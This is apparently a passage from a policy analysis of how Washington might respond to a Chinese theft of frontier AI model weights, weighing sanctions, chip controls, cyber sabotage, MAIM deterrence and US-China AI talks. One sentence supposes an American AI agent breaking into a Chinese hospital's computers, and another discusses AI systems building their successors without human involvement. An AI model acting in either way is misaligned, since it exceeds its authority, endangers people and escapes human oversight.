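A slow response matters more for a stolen model than for stolen wiretap lists, because other developers soon catch up. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's scale, which combines many tests into a single score, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, and Kimi K2.6, an open model that China's Moonshot released the same week, scored 152.

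The first telecom sanctions came 143 days after the first press report. If the US responded as slowly to the theft of a new model's weights, the response would come about three weeks after freely available models had caught up with the stolen one, assuming they take four months (about 122 days) to do so.

Other estimates of the thief's lead are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber ability, the ability an intelligence service would probably value most. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the best American ones across dozens of tests. The table shows how much of each lead would remain on day 143.

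| Estimate | Lag | Lead left on day 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open models, general ability | 4 months | None |
| Epoch AI, open models, cyber ability | 6–7 months | 40–70 days |
| 80,000 Hours, Chinese models | 6.5 months | About 55 days |

*How far behind are open models*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half. If Epoch's figure needed the same correction, the lead would last nearly eight months and up to 100 days of it would remain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

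The comparison between the two periods is rough. The 143 days come from a single case and start with a newspaper story, so they leave out nearly three months in which the FBI already knew about the intrusions. Epoch's four months start when a lab releases a model, so thieves would have a longer lead if they took an unreleased model and a shorter one if the model had been on sale for months.

A stolen model could also help its new owner develop the next one. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, supposes that such a theft would let China speed up its AI research by nearly 50 per cent. Over 143 days, China would gain about 70 extra days of progress, and it would keep that gain after open models had caught up with the stolen one. The real gain might be much smaller, because Chinese developers can already use strong open models and buy access to American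 ones through resellers.

These limits concern how much a response could still reduce the thief's gains from the stolen model. A penalty meant to deter the next theft could work even after the model was obsolete, although a long delay would suggest that Washington was reluctant to impose one.

### What each response could still achieve

Sanctions on the MSS would be as symbolic after a theft of model weights as after the telecom spying. A Chinese AI company that used the stolen model would be a better target. It might want foreign customers, investors and cloud services, so it would have more to lose than a contractor that worked only for the ministry. But the Treasury would need evidence that the company had the model, and sanctions could not stop it from running the model.

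Chip controls would limit how much China could do with the model. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. In crude terms, China could run about a sixteenth as many copies of it as the United States could, even if it used every chip it had. That would be a serious disadvantage in AI research, where a lab wants to run thousands of copies at once. It would matter much less to an intelligence service that wanted a few copies to look for flaws in American networks.

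The government can tighten chip controls quickly. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule, effective three days later, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States.

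A similar rule would still be useful on day 150 because it would not depend on getting the stolen files back. But it would not remove chips already in China, and China, which threatened countermeasures over the November rule, could respond by restricting minerals. Trump has also been inconsistent about chips. He allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025 and, according to HeadTopics, suggested in November that China might be able to buy the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years.

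Sabotaging the stolen copy would be almost pointless after the first few days. The thief could keep spares on disconnected drives, and American hackers would have to destroy them all. Damaging the computers that ran the model could achieve more, because chips and cooling systems take time to replace. Disconnecting a data centre from the internet would not fully protect it. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges that had no internet connection.

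But Stuxnet took years to prepare. If Cyber Command had no access to the right Chinese data centre when the theft happened, it probably would not gain access within 150 days. Physically damaging a data centre could also count as a use of force under international law, a very severe response to copying a file.

A missile strike would destroy chips much more reliably, but it would risk war between two nuclear powers and might miss backup copies of the weights. Stealing weights is not an armed attack, so it would not justify a strike in self-defence. A president would be very unlikely to order one over the theft alone.

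### Deterring rivals from building superintelligence

Some AI strategists have nevertheless proposed threatening attacks on data centres, for a different purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

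Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as striking data centres. The fear of losing the project is supposed to deter states from trying.

The proposal gives little support for punishing a theft of weights. Its escalation ladder puts stolen weights in the same band as covert sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that security could keep out a superpower. A Chinese theft would therefore be one of the hostile acts they already expect between rivals, well below an open attack.

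Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguished MAIM from retaliation. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's AI project because it sees the project as an imminent threat, whether or not the rival has attacked anyone. The threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out. Their clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. A theft of weights would cross that line only if China then used the stolen model for such a recursion.

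The two writers also think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, deterring theft could make an attack more likely. But every theft creates another copy that terrorists or criminals could eventually get.

Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. It depends on states knowing how close their rivals are to superintelligence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Theft would make it harder still, because a large training run needs huge data centres that satellites can see, but a country that has stolen a model can skip the training.

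*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects more generally that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, and that this makes miscalculation more likely. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having rivals destroy it, so it may as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection.

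*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but expects it only to slow AI progress, and warns of military escalation. If labs became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* considers the danger of escalation real because great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes launched preventive wars.

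This creates a conflict between preventing theft and keeping MAIM stable, because many of the measures that would stop Chinese hackers from copying weights would also stop them from sabotaging a project. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Rivals might see it that way if a lab followed RAND's advice and tried to keep out the most capable states. For the next few years, though, the much more immediate problem is that the labs' security is too weak to prevent theft.

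### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes an American reprisal after a theft of model weights. In the scenario, Chinese spies steal a model, Agent-2, from the fictional American lab OpenBrain in February 2027. A monitoring system detects the transfer, which shows "unmistakable" signs of a state operation, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House.

The president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, China's leading AI developer. But China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power into one heavily protected zone with no outside network connections, so the attacks cause no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The US government also adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, mainly to prevent further thefts.

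This scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence of what would happen, but it shows what a quick reprisal would need. OpenBrain notices the theft at once and tells the government, and nobody doubts who is responsible. That is much faster than anything in the telecom case. The scenario is more realistic about security, since OpenBrain has reached RAND's level 3 by mid-2026, close to the reported rating of OpenAI and Anthropic.

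The attacks fail because China prepared for them. American hackers might do more damage if China's chips were spread among companies with ordinary internet connections. But a government that planned to steal a leading model would have good reason to protect the computers that would run it. Another AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, includes a similar theft that succeeds without being subtle.

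### Has Washington drawn a red line?

The White House has promised to secure American AI models and to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable for distillation, but neither promise included a penalty for a government that steals model weights.

Katherine Sutton's threshold for an act of war includes attacks that clearly aim to harm the economy or the military. Officials could apply it to a theft of model weights, which would harm an American company, but they would have to interpret it broadly because China's main purpose would be to help itself.

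Earlier measures aimed to protect models without threatening anyone who stole them. In October 2024 President Biden made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top priority for intelligence collection. In January 2025 his administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, days before companies would have had to comply.

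US officials may have privately warned Beijing against stealing a frontier model, or drawn up a classified plan for responding to such a theft. Only the warning could deter China, because China would not know about the plan.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines need not be precise. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never defined exactly what would bring a military response. But a blackout would be obvious and would endanger lives, so a rival can be fairly sure that the United States would respond. The quiet theft of a model's files looks much more like the spying that Washington has tolerated, so China would be more likely to misjudge the response unless the United States described it beforehand.

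### What would push for a harder response and what would hold it back

The administration would find it hard to treat the theft as routine, because it sees AI as a race. Its AI plan is called *Winning the Race*. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Officials who agreed would see a stolen model as the loss of much of the American lead.

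Supporters of a tougher line on technology have also gained some influence. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the November chip restrictions, and describes newly exposed divisions in the administration. Washington imposed the restrictions in the same week as a summit, so the trade truce does not rule out every measure that Beijing dislikes.

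Trade would still hold the president back. China could restrict minerals again, or stop buying American farm products. Trump went to Shenzhen soon after Republican losses in the midterm elections and planned to ask Xi to do more for American farmers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes an analyst who thought a farm deal could help Trump at home. Trump also told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge.

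The AI talks with China would give Washington another, weaker reason for restraint. When Xi visited in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence" where China uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

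Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the US and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models, but it is unclear whether the channel for these warnings covers theft. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model would count as an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

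Bessent's description fits accidents better than theft. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, both governments would want to establish quickly that it was not a deliberate attack. After a theft, Washington would accuse Beijing, which would deny it.

The channel might still have a limited use. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). American officials could ask China to apply those principles to any powerful model it had, without requiring it to admit a theft.

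China might leave the dialogue if the United States retaliated, as it left the earlier cyber talks after the 2014 indictments. At this stage, that would be a modest loss. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times' preview of the talks, thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump would probably care much more about the threat to mineral supplies.

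### Rhetoric, authority and action

The rhetoric would almost certainly be harsher. A stolen model is easy to describe as stolen American property, and Trump complains about China's trade practices much more readily than about its spying. Legislators who wanted retaliation for the telecom breaches would demand it again, citing a more valuable loss. But the strong rhetoric after the telecom breaches was followed by few penalties.

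The government already has most of the legal authority it would need. The order that the Treasury used against Sichuan Juxinhe also covers large thefts of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The 2023 trade secrets law requires sanctions, although the president can waive them in the national interest. Cyber Command could act under the 2018 law if the president made the required finding.

Congress might require labs to protect their weights to a set standard. That would do more to prevent a second theft than any new power to retaliate, but the labs might resist it, as the carriers resisted the FCC's rules.

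A theft of model weights would most likely lead to sanctions on a Chinese AI company, tighter chip controls and, if an employee had helped, a prosecution. Those penalties would be heavier than the ones for Salt Typhoon, though a summit or a threat to mineral supplies could postpone them. The United States might also secretly attack the thief's data centre, and the public might never learn of it. An open attack is much less likely unless China used the stolen model to damage American infrastructure, in which case Washington would be responding mainly to the damage.
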